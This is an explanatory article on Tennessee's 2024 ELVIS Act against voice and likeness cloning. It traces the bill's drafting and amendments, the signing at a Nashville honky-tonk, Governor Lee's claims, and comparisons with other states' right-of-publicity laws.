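# Governor Bill Lee's signing of the ELVIS Act at a Nashville honky-tonk, March 21, 2024

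## How the bill was written and passed, January to March 2024

The Ensuring Likeness, Voice, and Image Security Act, or ELVIS Act, is a Tennessee law that gives every person a property right in their own voice and treats an imitation of that voice like a recording of it. Governor Bill Lee, a Republican, signed it on the stage of a Nashville country music bar on March 21, 2024, and it took effect on July 1. Its supporters wanted a defense against AI voice clones, which are synthetic speech or singing that listeners take for a real person's. The act renamed and partly rewrote a forty-year-old statute that Tennessee had passed because of Elvis Presley.

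### The 1984 Act and the songs it missed

A right of publicity is a person's legal right to control how others use their identity, such as their name, image or voice. In the United States it is mostly a matter of state law, so its reach varies by state. Advertising is the standard case. Benjamin Sheffner told a US Senate subcommittee that people in virtually every state can sue over the unauthorized use of their face on a billboard, a coffee mug or a cereal box (*Testimony of Benjamin S. Sheffner*, 2024).

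Presley died in 1977, and a fight over who controlled his identity reached the courts the same year. *Why Tennessee's ELVIS Act Is the King of Artificial Intelligence Protections* (Fowler and Fowler, 2025) traces the state's law to a case about pewter statuettes of Presley, sold without permission from the company that held the exclusive license. A federal trial court held that Presley's right of publicity had passed to his estate, but the Sixth Circuit, the regional federal appeals court, reversed the ruling in 1980. The judges saw no good way to decide how long an inherited right should last or whether it was taxable. They pointed out that nobody can sue for defamation of the dead, and they doubted that letting heirs own a celebrity's fame would produce more or better art.

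Tennessee's legislature, the General Assembly, responded with the Personal Rights Protection Act of 1984 (the 1984 Act). Rowe's *The Wonder of Two* says that the Presley estate pushed for the law and that commentators called it the "Elvis law." The 1984 Act gave every individual, "living or dead," an inheritable property right in their name, photograph and likeness. Three years later a Tennessee appeals court found an inheritable right of publicity in the common law, independent of the statute.

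Although the 1984 Act was made on behalf of a singer, it did not mention voice. Its opening clause granted a right "in any medium in any manner," but its liability clause, which Justia's *2010 Tennessee Code* (2010) reproduces, covered only uses "as an item of commerce" for advertising, selling or fundraising. Courts enforced that limit. *All Shook Up* (Rodgers, 2025) cites a 2011 case in which a local news anchor objected to an article on a gossip website. The federal court found no violation because nothing connected the anchor's name and picture to extra visitors or advertising revenue.

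Voice cloning fell largely outside the law because a song is not an advertisement. To clone a singer's voice, a developer trains a model on recordings of the singer until it learns the patterns of the voice. The model can then generate new words in that voice or convert somebody else's singing into it. The best-known result was "Heart on My Sleeve," a 2023 song that seemed to feature Drake and The Weeknd, though neither had sung on it. It went viral before streaming services took it down. A Tennessee singer in the same position would have had a weak claim under the 1984 Act, but perhaps a better one under the common law. In *Tennessee Legislature Sends Right of Publicity Bill to Governor's Desk* (2024), the legal scholar Jennifer Rothman explained that the common law likely covered voices already.

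### From a party to the governor's podium

By one account, the bill began with a conversation about AI at a 2023 party for hip-hop's fiftieth anniversary, not long after "Heart on My Sleeve." Gebre Waddell, who described the conversation to the Memphis Flyer, runs Sound Credit, a Memphis company that catalogs who did what on a recording. He was also secretary/treasurer of the Recording Academy, which presents the Grammy Awards. Waddell suggested adding AI language to some state's existing right-of-publicity law and using that to build momentum for a federal one. He wrote a draft and presented it over Zoom. The Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA), the trade body of the US record companies, soon drafted its own version. Waddell recalled that the press conference came next.

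This account is Waddell's own, and he did not say how much of his wording the RIAA kept. Some evidence supports it. Justin J. Pearson, a Democratic representative from Memphis, credited Waddell on the House floor in March, and the bill amended the existing statute, as Waddell described.

The press conference took place on January 10, 2024, in a historic Nashville recording studio. WPLN, Nashville's public radio station, placed it in RCA Studio B, while *Governor Bill Lee Introduces ELVIS Act For Likeness, Voice & Image Protection* (Cantrell, 2024) placed it in Studio A. Mitch Glazier, the head of the RIAA, hosted and spent nearly five minutes reading out the organizations, record companies and musicians present. Lee traced the bill's name to the 1984 Act, which he said the state had passed partly because of "the robbing of the Elvis identity." He told the musicians in the room that each of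 them had a unique gift that nobody should copy, steal or mock.

The governor's office also made an economic case for the bill. Its announcement, *Tennessee First in the Nation to Address AI Impact on Music Industry* (2024), credited the state's music industry with more than 61,617 jobs and $5.8 billion of economic output. About twenty groups supported the bill, including songwriters' associations, royalty collectors and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA. None of them was a film studio or technology company. Members of the US House had unveiled a federal bill on the same subject, the No AI FRAUD Act, hours before Lee spoke.

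Lee gave the bill to the Republican majority leaders, William Lamberth in the House and Jack Johnson in the Senate. With those sponsors and a Republican supermajority, the bill was very likely to pass in some form, so opponents concentrated on its wording.

### The February hearings

Lamberth filed House Bill 2091 on January 24, and the House Banking and Consumer Affairs Subcommittee heard testimony on February 13. Two of the witnesses were artists speaking for the Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of creative-industry groups that campaigns on AI. The actor and singer Chrissy Metz said that years of work and a person's reputation could be "torn down in a moment by an unaccountable deepfake," as the Nashville Songwriters Association International reported in *Landmark ELVIS Act Builds Momentum in Tennesssee House* (2024). The songwriter Jamie Moore objected to a machine taking a writer's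 "lived experience in seconds." Moore's complaint was about machines writing songs, which the bill did not address. The bill protected voices and likenesses, so a song in Moore's style sung by an unrecognizable voice would have stayed legal.

The Motion Picture Association, which represents the big film studios, and TechNet, a trade group whose members include OpenAI, Google and Amazon, opposed the bill as drafted. TechNet found the language too broad and warned of unintended consequences. Ben Sheffner, the studios' lawyer, told the subcommittee that the old restriction to commercial uses was "crucial" because it kept people from using the law to censor portrayals of themselves in films, documentaries and news broadcasts. This account of his testimony comes from HODL FM, a cryptocurrency news site and not the best of sources, but it matches what he told the US Senate subcommittee in April.

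Sheffner argued there that films get complete protection under the First Amendment, the US Constitution's guarantee of free speech, even though studios make them for profit. People who dislike their portrayal sue anyway, and they usually lose, but slowly. Sheffner's example was a convicted murderer who sued over a television drama about the case. A New York court at first barred the broadcast, and the litigation ran for eight years before the broadcaster won. Sheffner's point was that such lawsuits do damage whoever wins, so the statute needs an explicit exemption for films that a judge can apply early. This was a good argument against the bill as filed, which contained only the old exemption for news, public affairs and sports, and narrowed it.

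The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), another technology trade group, had written to the subcommittee the day before the hearing. CCIA (2024) argued that the law should target the person who made the fake, because the developer of an AI system cannot foresee what each user will do with it. In a television interview that Al-Sibai quoted in *Experts Slam Tennessee's New Law Banning AI Impersonations*, Joseph Fishman, a law professor at Vanderbilt University, said the bill would threaten a Johnny Cash tribute band, which deceives nobody.

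Jessie Richard, the RIAA's senior vice president for public policy, answered critics at the hearing by saying that those who wanted "categorical exemptions" wanted to allow uses of other people's voices that the First Amendment does not protect. The subcommittee approved the bill unanimously.

Two weeks later, on February 27, the commerce committees of both chambers did the same. Nearly 60 music advocates met legislators that day, according to the Recording Academy. The singers Natalie Grant and Matt Maher testified, one in each chamber, and David Hodges, a songwriter and co-founder of the band Evanescence, spoke in both. Hodges said, in remarks published by the Nashville Scene, that adding the word "voice" would make it "crystal clear" that an unauthorized AI-generated recording was open to legal action. The songwriters' association had used nearly the same sentence in January. That description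 understates the bill, because adding "voice" alone would still have let a singer sue only over advertising, merchandise or fundraising.

### What the Act provides

The enacted text, Tennessee General Assembly's *Public Chapter No. 588* (2024), defines a "voice" as a sound that is "readily identifiable and attributable to a particular individual," whether it contains the person's actual voice or a simulation. On a plain reading, the person does not have to be famous. Rodgers gives the example of a worker who fakes a colleague's voice and passes the recording around the office.

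The bill allows civil suits on three grounds. The first is the old advertising claim, with voice added and the words "as an item of commerce" deleted. The second is a new claim against anyone who publishes, performs, distributes or otherwise makes available a person's voice or likeness while knowing that the person did not authorize it. The defendant need not have been selling anything, so this claim could cover another song like "Heart on My Sleeve." The third is a claim against anyone who knowingly distributes software or other technology whose primary purpose or function is to produce a particular person's photograph, voice or likeness without permission.

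Legislators kept the 1984 definition of "likeness," which is the use of an individual's image "for commercial purposes." This complicates the publication claim because, read literally, the new law drops the commercial requirement more clearly for voices than for faces.

The ELVIS Act also lets a label sue if it has an exclusive recording contract with an artist or an exclusive license to distribute the artist's recordings. The label doesn't need to own the artist's publicity rights, according to the Tennessee page of Rothman's Roadmap to the Right of Publicity. Those rights last ten years after death and then continue until the heirs leave them commercially unused for two years. The act counts a recording's commercial availability as use, so an estate can keep the rights alive just by keeping the artist's records on sale.

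### What changed between the drafts

All of these provisions except tool liability are the same in the enacted law as in the filed bill, the Tennessee General Assembly's *House Bill 2091* (2024). The differences come from a single amendment, which the House adopted on March 4.

| | As filed, January 24 | As enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Tool liability: what the tool mainly produces | "an individual's" photograph, voice or likeness | the photograph, voice or likeness of "a particular, identifiable" individual |
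| Tool liability: what the distributor must know | no requirement | that there was no authorization |
| Exempt uses | news, public affairs and sports | the same, plus comment, criticism, scholarship, satire and parody; portrayals of real people in films and other audiovisual works; fleeting or incidental uses; advertisements for exempt works |
| Condition on the exemptions | they apply only as far as the First Amendment protects the use | the same |

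The narrowing of tool liability matters most to companies that sell general voice-cloning services. The filed wording could well have covered an app that clones whatever voice a customer uploads, since the app's purpose is to produce individuals' voices. The enacted wording better fits a model built to sing as one named artist. The new knowledge requirement is clumsy because liability comes from distributing the *tool*, but the defendant must know that distributing the *voice* was unauthorized. A court will have to work out what that means for someone who only distributes software.

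The film exemption covers "a representation of the individual as the individual's self," unless the work is meant to pass, and does pass, for an authentic recording in which the person took part. An actor can therefore play Presley in a biopic, but the exemption would not cover a fabricated "lost" concert film passed off as real. Since the exemption is limited to audiovisual works, a song released as audio alone would have to qualify under another one, such as the exemption for parody or comment.

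CCIA had asked for eight exemptions in February, and five of them are in the enacted law in some form. The film studios wanted some of the same things, so CCIA's letter may not be the reason. A sixth exemption, for any use that the First Amendment protects, became a condition on all the others. That condition keeps much of what Richard had argued for. A parody is exempt only to the extent that the Constitution already protects it, so a filmmaker or comedian who gets sued may still have to pay to argue the constitutional question in court, which is the expense Sheffner had complained about.

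Legislators refused the two requests that would have shielded online platforms and the providers of general-purpose AI tools. On March 12, after both chambers had passed the bill, the association asked Lee to veto it. In that letter, CCIA (2024) conceded that the amendment had improved the rule on tools, but it still thought the publication claim was broad enough to cover tribute bands, karaoke recordings and school talent shows.

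That worry is easier to understand given that neither version of the bill contains the words "artificial intelligence." Waddell's idea had been to add AI language to the statute, but the General Assembly passed a rule about simulated voices, however someone makes them. Its closest reference to AI is the phrase "algorithm, software, tool, or other technology." The law will not go out of date when the technology changes. But human impersonators also simulate voices, and although lawmakers gave assurances that they did not mean the law to apply to cover bands, they wrote no exemption for them.

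The criminal penalty predates the ELVIS Act. Justia's copy of the 2010 Tennessee code already lists unauthorized use as a Class A misdemeanor, the state's most serious class of misdemeanor. A comparison of the old and new statutes by Rothman's Roadmap to the Right of Publicity (2024) shows that legislators left that sentence unchanged. But the penalty applies to any unauthorized use "as defined in subsection (a)," which they rewrote, so publishing a voice clone can now be a crime as well as grounds for a suit. Al-Sibai also reported fines of $50,000 for each unauthorized cloning service, but the Act contains no such figure. A successful plaintiff recovers actual damages plus the defendant's profits, or three times that sum if the plaintiff is a member of the armed forces.

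### The votes

The House passed the amended bill on March 4 by 93 votes to 0. On March 7 the Senate took up the House bill in place of its own, withdrew a pending amendment, and passed the bill 30 to 0, according to the bill history in Open States' *HB 2091* (2024). Many accounts call the passage unanimous. It was "near-unanimous" only in the sense that six of the 99 House seats and three of the 33 Senate seats are missing from the count.

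The bill had bipartisan support from early on. LegiScan's *Votes* (2024) lists 29 Republican and 15 Democratic sponsors, which matches the 44 House names on the enacted bill. They included Karen Camper, the House Democratic leader, and Justin Jones, whom House Republicans had expelled less than a year earlier over a gun-control protest on the chamber floor. Raumesh Akbari, the Senate Democratic leader, also signed on. Fortune (2024) contrasted the vote with the continuing clashes between the Republican supermajority and the small Democratic minority.

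The bill reached Lee's desk on March 19. He signed it two days later.

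## The signing at Robert's Western World: who came and what Lee said

Robert's Western World is a honky-tonk, a bar with live country music, on Lower Broadway in downtown Nashville. Tourists crowd in for traditional country and fried bologna sandwiches, according to Kruesi's Associated Press report, *Country music heartland Tennessee becomes first state to protect musicians from AI* (2024). NewsChannel 5 announced the signing for noon on Thursday, March 21. Lee signed the bill from the stage, according to Pollstar's *Tennessee Enacts ELVIS Act, First-Of-Its-Kind Protection For Musicians Against AI Abuse* (2024). Pictures of Patsy Cline, Roy Acuff and Dolly Parton hung on the wall behind him, according to a photo caption in Newsday (2024).

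The room was packed. Lee joked about slipping into Robert's incognito for dates with his wife, Maria, and lawmakers swapped stories about their own weekend visits. Lee called the event the "coolest bill signing ever." Pluribus News' *Tenn. Gov signs bill to protect musicians from AI* (2024) and WZTV's *Inside a honky tonk, Tennessee governor signs ELVIS Act* both include the quote.

RIAA's *ELVIS Act Becomes Law as Tennessee Leads the Nation* (2024) called the event a press conference, which seems fair, since the venue had no legal effect. But the place mattered to the performers. The country singer Chris Janson told the crowd about busking up and down the street and begging for a gig. He said that for a kid from somewhere else, singing in a Lower Broadway honky-tonk "means they made it."

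### Who attended

The best evidence of who attended is a set of photo captions and the guest list in the RIAA's press release. The photographer was working for the Human Artistry Campaign, so the pictures probably overrepresent the people the campaign most wanted to show.

| Role | Present at the signing |
|---|---|
| Legislators | William Lamberth and Jack Johnson, the bill's sponsors; Cameron Sexton, speaker of the House |
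| Country singers | Luke Bryan, Chris Janson, Drew Baldridge, Harper Grace |
| Christian and other artists | Natalie Grant, Matt Maher, Bernie Herms, Maggie Rose, Wendy Moten |
| RIAA | Mitch Glazier, its head; Jessie Richard, who had answered critics at the February hearing |
| Recording Academy | Todd Dupler, its chief lobbyist; Gebre Waddell, its secretary/treasurer; Ken Shepherd, a trustee of its Memphis chapter |
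| Other Memphis guests | Pat Mitchell Worley and Isaac Daniel of the Stax Music Academy and Stax Museum; Jerry Phillips of Sam Phillips Recording; Anthony Corder of the band Tora Tora |

Sexton is named in a Fox News caption, and Dupler in a caption in Cantrell (2024), published in *JUST IN* on the day of the signing. One RIAA caption also lists Jordan Hamlin, Jackie Jones, Morna Willens and Erin Burr, without their roles. TheWrap's *Tennessee Becomes First State to Enact Law That Protects Musicians From AI* also lists JesseLee Jones and Emily Ann Jones among the musicians.

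Several guests had worked on the bill. Grant and Maher had testified for it, and Waddell, by his own account, had written the first draft. Waddell also chaired the Tennessee Entertainment Commission, which promotes film and music. The governor's press release, State of Tennessee's *PHOTOS* (2024), lists the commission among the "industry groups" supporting the bill, although it is a state body. The bill had Democratic sponsors, but the captions name no Democratic legislators.

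Harvey Mason jr., the chief executive of the Recording Academy, is not on any of these lists, but he sent a statement calling the law a "groundbreaking achievement" and "just the beginning" of the Academy's work on AI. Moiya McTier, an adviser to the Human Artistry Campaign, and Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the chief negotiator of SAG-AFTRA, also appear only in written statements. Fox News (2024) reported that Crabtree-Ireland hoped lawmakers elsewhere would use the act as a model.

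Some accounts don't distinguish the guests at the signing from the bill's supporters in general. The RIAA says the singers Lindsay Ell and Michael W. Smith spoke about the dangers of voice clones while the bill was moving through the legislature, but it doesn't say either was at Robert's. Nor does it say that Chrissy Metz, Jamie Moore and David Hodges, who had all spoken for the bill in February, were there. The songwriters' associations and royalty collectors named in the governor's release had endorsed the bill, but that doesn't mean they sent anyone to the signing.

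### Lee's argument

Lee said that "many things" about AI are positive, but that once it has "fallen into the hands of bad actors," "it can destroy this industry." He said artists have "unique God-given gifts" that transform people's lives, and that AI can steal and impersonate those gifts to produce "fake works that rob those artists of their intellectual property." The Recording Academy reported that Lee credited the artists' success to this property and said of its theft, "we can't let that happen." He concluded that Tennessee should lead on the issue and was doing so with the first bill of its kind.

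Lee said the state had a particular reason to care because the music industry had "forged and created the identity of this state." He also credited the musicians with much of what was happening in the country, and offered the law as a "blueprint" for other states.

Lee's argument is weakest where it moves from imitation to stolen property. A cloned voice can sing a new song without copying any existing recording or composition, and Tennessee's statute gave singers no property right in their voices until the ELVIS Act added one, though courts might have found such a right in the common law. His point is more convincing as a reason to make the voice property than as a description of theft from people who already owned it.

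Lee's talk of bad actors also describes the law too narrowly. Someone who knowingly publishes an unauthorized voice clone can be liable even without bad motives, so an admiring fan could lose a lawsuit unless an exemption applied.

Speaking to reporters just after the signing, Lee put less weight on economic harm. Artists "have a uniqueness that is theirs and theirs alone," he said, and it certainly did not belong to artificial intelligence. Lamberth had similarly told the musicians that the law was "preserving the magic of what it is to have a soul." On this view, copying a singer's voice is wrong even if the singer loses no money. This view better fits the act's new publication claim, which does not depend on advertising. The argument about a threatened industry would have justified a narrower law, aimed at fakes that compete with real records.

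Kruesi reported that supporters, including Lee, acknowledged that the legislation was untested. Kruesi also questioned how well it would shield artists from having their work "scraped and replicated" by AI. The doubt about scraping is reasonable, because the act covers imitations and the tools for making them but doesn't explicitly require developers to get permission to collect recordings and train a model on them.

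### The claim about music jobs

Lee also told reporters, "We employ more people in Tennessee in the music industry than any other state." He was wrong; Tennessee ranks fifth, behind California, New York, Texas and Florida, according to a state report, the Tennessee Entertainment Commission's *Impact of the Creative Economy in Tennessee* (2025). The commission found about 23,700 music jobs in Tennessee in 2024, including self-employed musicians.

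Music does account for a larger share of the workforce in Tennessee than in any other state, at more than twice the national average. Lee may have had that ranking in mind, and it would have supported his argument just as well.

Lee's press release repeated the figures of 61,617 jobs and $5.8 billion that his office had announced in January, along with the claim that the music industry "fills over 4,500 music venues." These figures come from *The U.S. Music Industries* (2021), a study by the economists Robert Stoner and Jéssica Dutra. It was commissioned by the RIAA, the trade body that had drafted a version of the bill.

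The numbers cover more than most readers would assume. The economists counted radio, instrument makers, music teachers, agents and concert promoters as part of the music industry, and used a multiplier to estimate how many more jobs this activity supported in other businesses. This helps explain why the total is more than two and a half times the state's own count. The data were from 2018, before the pandemic, and were about six years old when Lee signed the bill.

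Even on this generous definition, Tennessee was far behind the leading states. By the study's count, California had 430,814 jobs, seven times Tennessee's number, and New York, Florida, Texas and Pennsylvania each had more than 100,000. It also put music's share of Tennessee's GDP at 1.8 percent, double the national average. The next edition, *The U.S. Music Industries* (Stoner and Dutra, 2024), appeared seven months after the signing and used data from 2020. Tennessee's total had risen to 67,281 jobs, the sixth highest of any state.

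The figure of 4,500 "venues" is a mistake. Skates (2021), in *'50 States Of Music' Website Shows Economic Impact Of Music Industry*, reported 4,502 music *establishments*, a statistical term for any place of business. In the later edition, about 93 percent of the country's music establishments are in a category made up of artists, agents, managers and promoters, so most of Tennessee's are unlikely to be places where people could hear a band. (The summary table in the 2021 publication lists 5,402 establishments for Tennessee and 4,502 for Texas, but that column appears to be out of order. The later edition lists 4,754 for Tennessee and 12,408 for Texas.) Several outlets repeated the venue figure, including Pluribus News and Michigan Public, whose *Tennessee becomes the first state to protect musicians and other artists* (2024) carried an NPR report.

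### Words that Lee did not say

Some of the remarks that news outlets credited to Lee are unsigned text from his office's press release. TheWrap quoted him as saying that artists faced "the theft of their integrity, identity, and humanity," and also attributed to him a sentence about "personalized generative AI cloning models and services." Neither passage is in quotation marks in the release. Jerkovich's *Country Music Stars Celebrate New Tennessee Law Protecting Against AI* also attributed the passage about cloning models to Lee.

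The release's only quotation from Lee begins "From Beale Street to Broadway, to Bristol and beyond," praises the state's artistic heritage and thanks the General Assembly for its partnership. Fox News presented it as something Lee said at the signing, but NPR traced it to the January press release, so his office was reusing it. Lee may have repeated it aloud at Robert's, though none of the other reports quotes it as part of the speech.

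The release describes the cloning service and a gap in the old law, but in the remarks that reporters wrote down, Lee talked about bad actors, God-given gifts and Tennessee's identity, and said very little about what the bill would change.

### What Bryan, Janson and Glazier said

Luke Bryan, the best-known performer there, said, "Stuff comes in on my phone and I can't tell it's not me." According to TheWrap, citing the Tennessean, Bryan added that managers had brought him AI recordings of their own artists and could not tell whether they were real. Listeners have little chance of hearing a difference that singers and their managers miss. Bryan's account was the most concrete evidence anyone offered at the ceremony that voice clones were already a problem, though it came from only one singer and he did not describe any lost income.

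Bryan sounded more confident about the law in the RIAA's release than in the Associated Press report. In the release, he said, "I know the ELVIS Act will help protect our voices." In the AP report, he said that "hopefully this will curb it and slow it down." Both quotations may be accurate, but the second is closer to what anyone could have known about a law that had not yet taken effect.

Janson was more worried about the future. TheWrap reported that he feared AI could make touring impossible and leave him unable to feed his kids. Fans can't go to concerts, Janson said, "if we don't put a stop to the fakeness." The connection isn't obvious, since a cloned voice can't perform live. Perhaps he meant that singers win their audiences through recordings, so enough fakes would eventually empty the concert halls too. But Janson also told the crowd that "the best song always wins," and if that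 were true, musicians would have less to fear from bad imitations. He described himself as a songwriter first and an artist second, though the act does more for the artist, since it protects a voice but not a songwriter's style.

Glazier, the head of the RIAA, talked about free speech, the main subject of dispute in the legislature. In remarks that Jerkovich quoted, he said the bill gave good guidance on what the First Amendment protects. Where a use is protected, "that's fine," Glazier said, and where it isn't, "Tennessee is going to act to protect artists." He accurately summarized the condition that legislators attached to the exemptions, but he did not address the film studios' objection about the cost of settling in court whether a use is protected. In a written statement, he looked ahead to laws from more states and from Congress.

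### Bristol, Brownsville and Memphis

In May, Lee took the act on a three-city tour that roughly followed the line about Beale Street, Broadway and Bristol. The tour started on Monday, May 6, with a ceremonial signing at the Birthplace of Country Music Museum in Bristol, according to *TN Governor Lee visits BPCM Museum in Bristol after signing ELVIS Act*, from the local station SuperTalk 92.9. The ceremony had no legal effect because the bill had been law since March.

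The next day Lee visited the Tina Turner Museum in Brownsville, a small city in West Tennessee. WBBJ-TV's *Gov. Bill Lee visits historic museum in celebration of ELVIS Act signing* quoted him as saying that the visit celebrated the new law but, "more importantly," the importance of music in Tennessee. He said that artists' voices and creativity were crucial to people's lives "but also for our economy." He added that the area was rich in music and heritage and that the law "protects what they've done for years." Lee said of the harm AI could do to artists, "We are preventing that in this state," though the act did not take effect until July 1.

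The Memphis stop was at the Stax Music Academy, whose representatives had come to Nashville for the original signing. Hoodline's *Gov. Bill Lee Touts Tennessee's ELVIS Act in Memphis* (2024) is a weaker source than the accounts from the other two cities because it is a summary, labeled "AI Assisted," of reports by the television station Action News 5 and the Commercial Appeal newspaper. It repeats the claim that Tennessee employs more people in music than any other state. Lee told the audience that the industry had been "a powerful part of the culture and the economy" for decades and longer. State Senator Brent Taylor attended, along with Stax students and alumni. Lee signed a copy of the act with a Sharpie, and Deanie Parker, a former Stax artist and publicist, got a laugh by holding up the pen.

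## Whether it was the first state law of its kind

### How the claim spread

The governor's office put "Tennessee First in the Nation to Address AI Impact on Music Industry" at the top of its January press release and used the line again in March. Lee went further at the January press conference, saying Tennessee would be "the first state in the country to protect artists' voices." The Associated Press report that quoted him, which Insurance Journal also ran as *Tennessee Launches Effort to Protect Songwriters and Singers from AI Mimickry* (2024), added that no state had enacted protections for "vocal likeness." Axios' *Gov. Lee pitches AI protections for Tennessee musicians* (2024) more cautiously attributed the claim to Lee's office.

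The January release from the Tennessee Governor's Office also made a more specific claim, that the bill would be the first "of its kind in the nation" to add voice to an existing law on likeness. In the March release, the state removed the words about being first from that sentence, perhaps because someone in the governor's office had noticed the other states' laws. The March release still opened with "first-of-its-kind legislation," and in it Jack Johnson, the Senate sponsor, called the act the first such law to protect musicians from "AI-generated synthetic media." Music Business Worldwide's *ELVIS Act signed into law in Tennessee* repeated the January wording.

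"First of its kind" is hard to check because it doesn't specify the kind of law, and reporters described that differently. Kruesi wrote for the AP that Tennessee was the first state to enact measures protecting music professionals from the dangers of AI. The NPR report on Michigan Public said the state had "made history" as the first to protect musicians from unauthorized AI impersonation. The New York Times wrote of a "first-in-the-nation bill" that added penalties for copying a performer's voice, in a story WRAL TechWire also ran as *Tennessee makes AI an outlaw to protect its country music and more*. TheWrap mentioned AI in its headline, but its opening sentence left AI out and wrongly credited Tennessee with the first state law against the misuse of artists' voices, images and likenesses, when such laws had existed for decades.

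Two outlets avoided the problem. Billboard's article, which ran on Radio X's site as *Tennessee Adopts ELVIS Act Protecting Artists Voices From AI Impersonation* (2024), used "for the first time" only about Tennessee's own statute. Bloomberg Government's *Taylor Swift’s Home State Bans Musical AI Fakes in ‘ELVIS’ Law* (2024) reported that Tennessee "appears to have gone further than any other state" in protecting performers from AI.

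### Older laws on voices

Tennessee was late to protect voices. Rodgers lists earlier statutes in Arkansas, California, Indiana, Nevada, New York, Oklahoma and Washington.

California enacted its statute in 1971, according to FindLaw's *Practitioner's Guide to California Right of Publicity Law*. The statute, *Civil Code section 3344*, lets people sue anyone who knowingly uses their voice without consent "on or in products, merchandise, or goods," or for advertising or selling. It covered voice by 1988 at the latest, when a federal appeals court quoted that provision in a case about an imitation of the singer Bette Midler.

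Ford's advertising agency wanted Midler for a 1985 car commercial. When her manager refused, the agency hired Ula Hedwig, who had been one of Midler's backup singers for ten years, and told her to sound as much like Midler's record as she could. Hedwig's friends thought they were hearing Midler. In *Midler v. Ford Motor Co.* (1988), the court held that section 3344 was "of no aid" to Midler, because the voice in the commercial was Hedwig's. But it also held that Midler could sue under California's common law, which makes it a civil wrong to deliberately imitate a professional singer's distinctive and widely known voice to sell a product. Rodgers describes the case as an application of the statute, which is the opposite of what the court decided. Judge John Noonan wrote in the court's opinion that to impersonate a singer's voice "is to pirate her identity," much the same argument Lee made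 at Robert's in 2024.

Under *Midler*, California's statute protected a singer's actual voice but not imitations of it. The common law covered imitations only when they were used to sell something. This gap matters for AI because a voice clone is arguably an imitation, although developers make it from recordings of the real singer, a possibility the court had no reason to consider. Tennessee's statute defines "voice" to include simulations, so a singer in Midler's position would have a claim under the statute itself.

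New York has protected living people's voices since 1995, but only against use in advertising or trade, according to the New York page of Rothman's Roadmap to the Right of Publicity. The state added a right that deals directly with computer-made performances when the governor signed New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the civil rights law* (2020) on November 30, 2020. Ochoa notes in *New York’s New Post-Mortem Right of Publicity Law Comes Into Effect* that the law took effect on May 29, 2021, and applies only to people who died on or after that date.

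The New York law defines a digital replica as a computer-generated performance so realistic that a reasonable observer would take it for the real person's. As it stood in March 2024, the section of New York Civil Rights Law titled *Right of Publicity* (2022) covered few uses of these replicas. Heirs could sue if someone used a dead performer's replica to play a fictional character in a scripted film or show, or to perform music live, but only if the public was likely to think the heirs had agreed. For a film or show, a clear disclaimer in the credits was a complete defense. The section would not have covered a new song released in a dead singer's cloned voice. New York did not widen the section until December 2025, according to the law firm Mitchell Silberberg & Knupp.

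Tennessee did not pass the first AI law of any kind, because New York had already passed a narrow one in 2020. The New York act also created a right to sue over sexually explicit depictions. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2021) discussed this right as a measure against deepfake pornography.

### Louisiana's law for living singers

The closest precedent is the Louisiana Legislature's *Allen Toussaint Legacy Act* (2022), which none of the news reports mentioned. It is named after a New Orleans songwriter and producer who died in 2015. The act took effect on August 1, 2022, nearly two years before the ELVIS Act, and gives both living and dead Louisianans a property right in the commercial use of their identity, including their voice and, for professional performers, any digital replica of it. The Louisiana law also undermines the AP's statement that Tennessee was one of only three states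 to treat such rights as property. The AP's January report named the other two as New York and California.

Louisiana's law exempts sound recordings unless they create an "unauthorized performance." The act defines a performance as a digital replica that substitutes for a professional performer in a work in which the performer did not appear. That fairly describes "Heart on My Sleeve." If someone had made a similar song imitating a Louisiana singer and sold it in the state, the singer could have had a case.

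The case might have failed. The definition of a digital replica leaves out a recording made entirely of "other sounds," even if those sounds imitate the performer. In *Louisiana's Allen Toussaint Legacy Act Heads to Governor's Desk*, Rothman (2022) explained that this language comes from federal copyright law, which lets people make sound-alike recordings. Lawmakers presumably had human imitators in mind, but a developer could argue that AI-generated singing is also made of other sounds. Rothman called the act's separate rule on replicas in scripted films and plays "very limited."

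### A free song in a star's voice

Suppose a fan uses AI to make a new song in a living star's voice and posts it online for free, with no advertising. The star did not agree to it, and the fan knows that.

| Law | Could the star sue? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Tennessee's 1984 Act | Almost certainly not | The act did not cover voice, and the fan advertised and sold nothing |
| California's statute | Probably not | The fan used a simulation, and a free song is hard to call merchandise or advertising |
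| New York's statutes | Probably not | The protection for living people covers only advertising and trade; the digital replica right is for the dead |
| ELVIS Act | Yes, and so could a record label that has the star under exclusive contract | The fan published the star's voice knowing that the star had not authorized it |

The common law would not help much in California, because the rule in *Midler* requires an imitation that sells a product. The outcome in Louisiana is less certain. The state's act covers only "commercial purposes," which would seem to protect the fan, but it defines those purposes to include use in connection with "performances." Read literally, that definition could cover even a free song, at least if the star lived in Louisiana and the fan posted it there.

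Lawyers have disagreed about whether the ELVIS Act's publication claim applies to noncommercial uses. Davis Wright Tremaine (2024) thought that "commercial exploitation" remained a critical question and wondered whether simply posting a voice replica online would count. Latham & Watkins noted in *The ELVIS Act* (2024) that neither of the new claims explicitly requires commercial use. Latham's reading is better because the advertising requirement appears only in the older claim, and Johnson's office told JD Supra (2024) that the act creates three separate causes of action.

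Winning might not bring the star much money, because the fan made no profit and the star would have to prove a loss. A court order to take the song down would probably be more useful.

### What Tennessee did first

Bloomberg Government's version of the claim is the best supported. Tennessee's law went further than those of three other states. The California and New York statutes give the star in the example little or no basis to sue, and Louisiana's provides one only on a strained reading.

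The Nashville Scene's narrower claim, that the act was the first in the nation to cover "an algorithm, software, tool or other technology, service or device," also seems right. Nothing in the California, New York or Louisiana statutes resembles this rule, and the law firm Proskauer called it "novel." The firm called the act as a whole only "one of the first" to deal with AI and the right of publicity in the era of generative AI, and pointed to New York's earlier law.

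It is doubtful that Tennessee was legally the first state to protect musicians from AI, given what Louisiana had passed in 2022, though the popular claim is defensible as a description of what legislators were trying to do. Rodgers defended the claim by calling the ELVIS Act the first legislation "explicitly protecting against AI renditions." But the act never mentions AI, and its definition of voice covers any simulation, including one by a human. The New York and Louisiana laws are more explicit about the technology because they refer to "computer-generated" replicas.

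### Rothman's warning about breadth

Jennifer Rothman paid little attention to which state was first. In the March 2024 analysis, Rothman called the addition of voice "useful and uncontroversial" and was surprised that a state with such a large recording industry had left it out in 1984.

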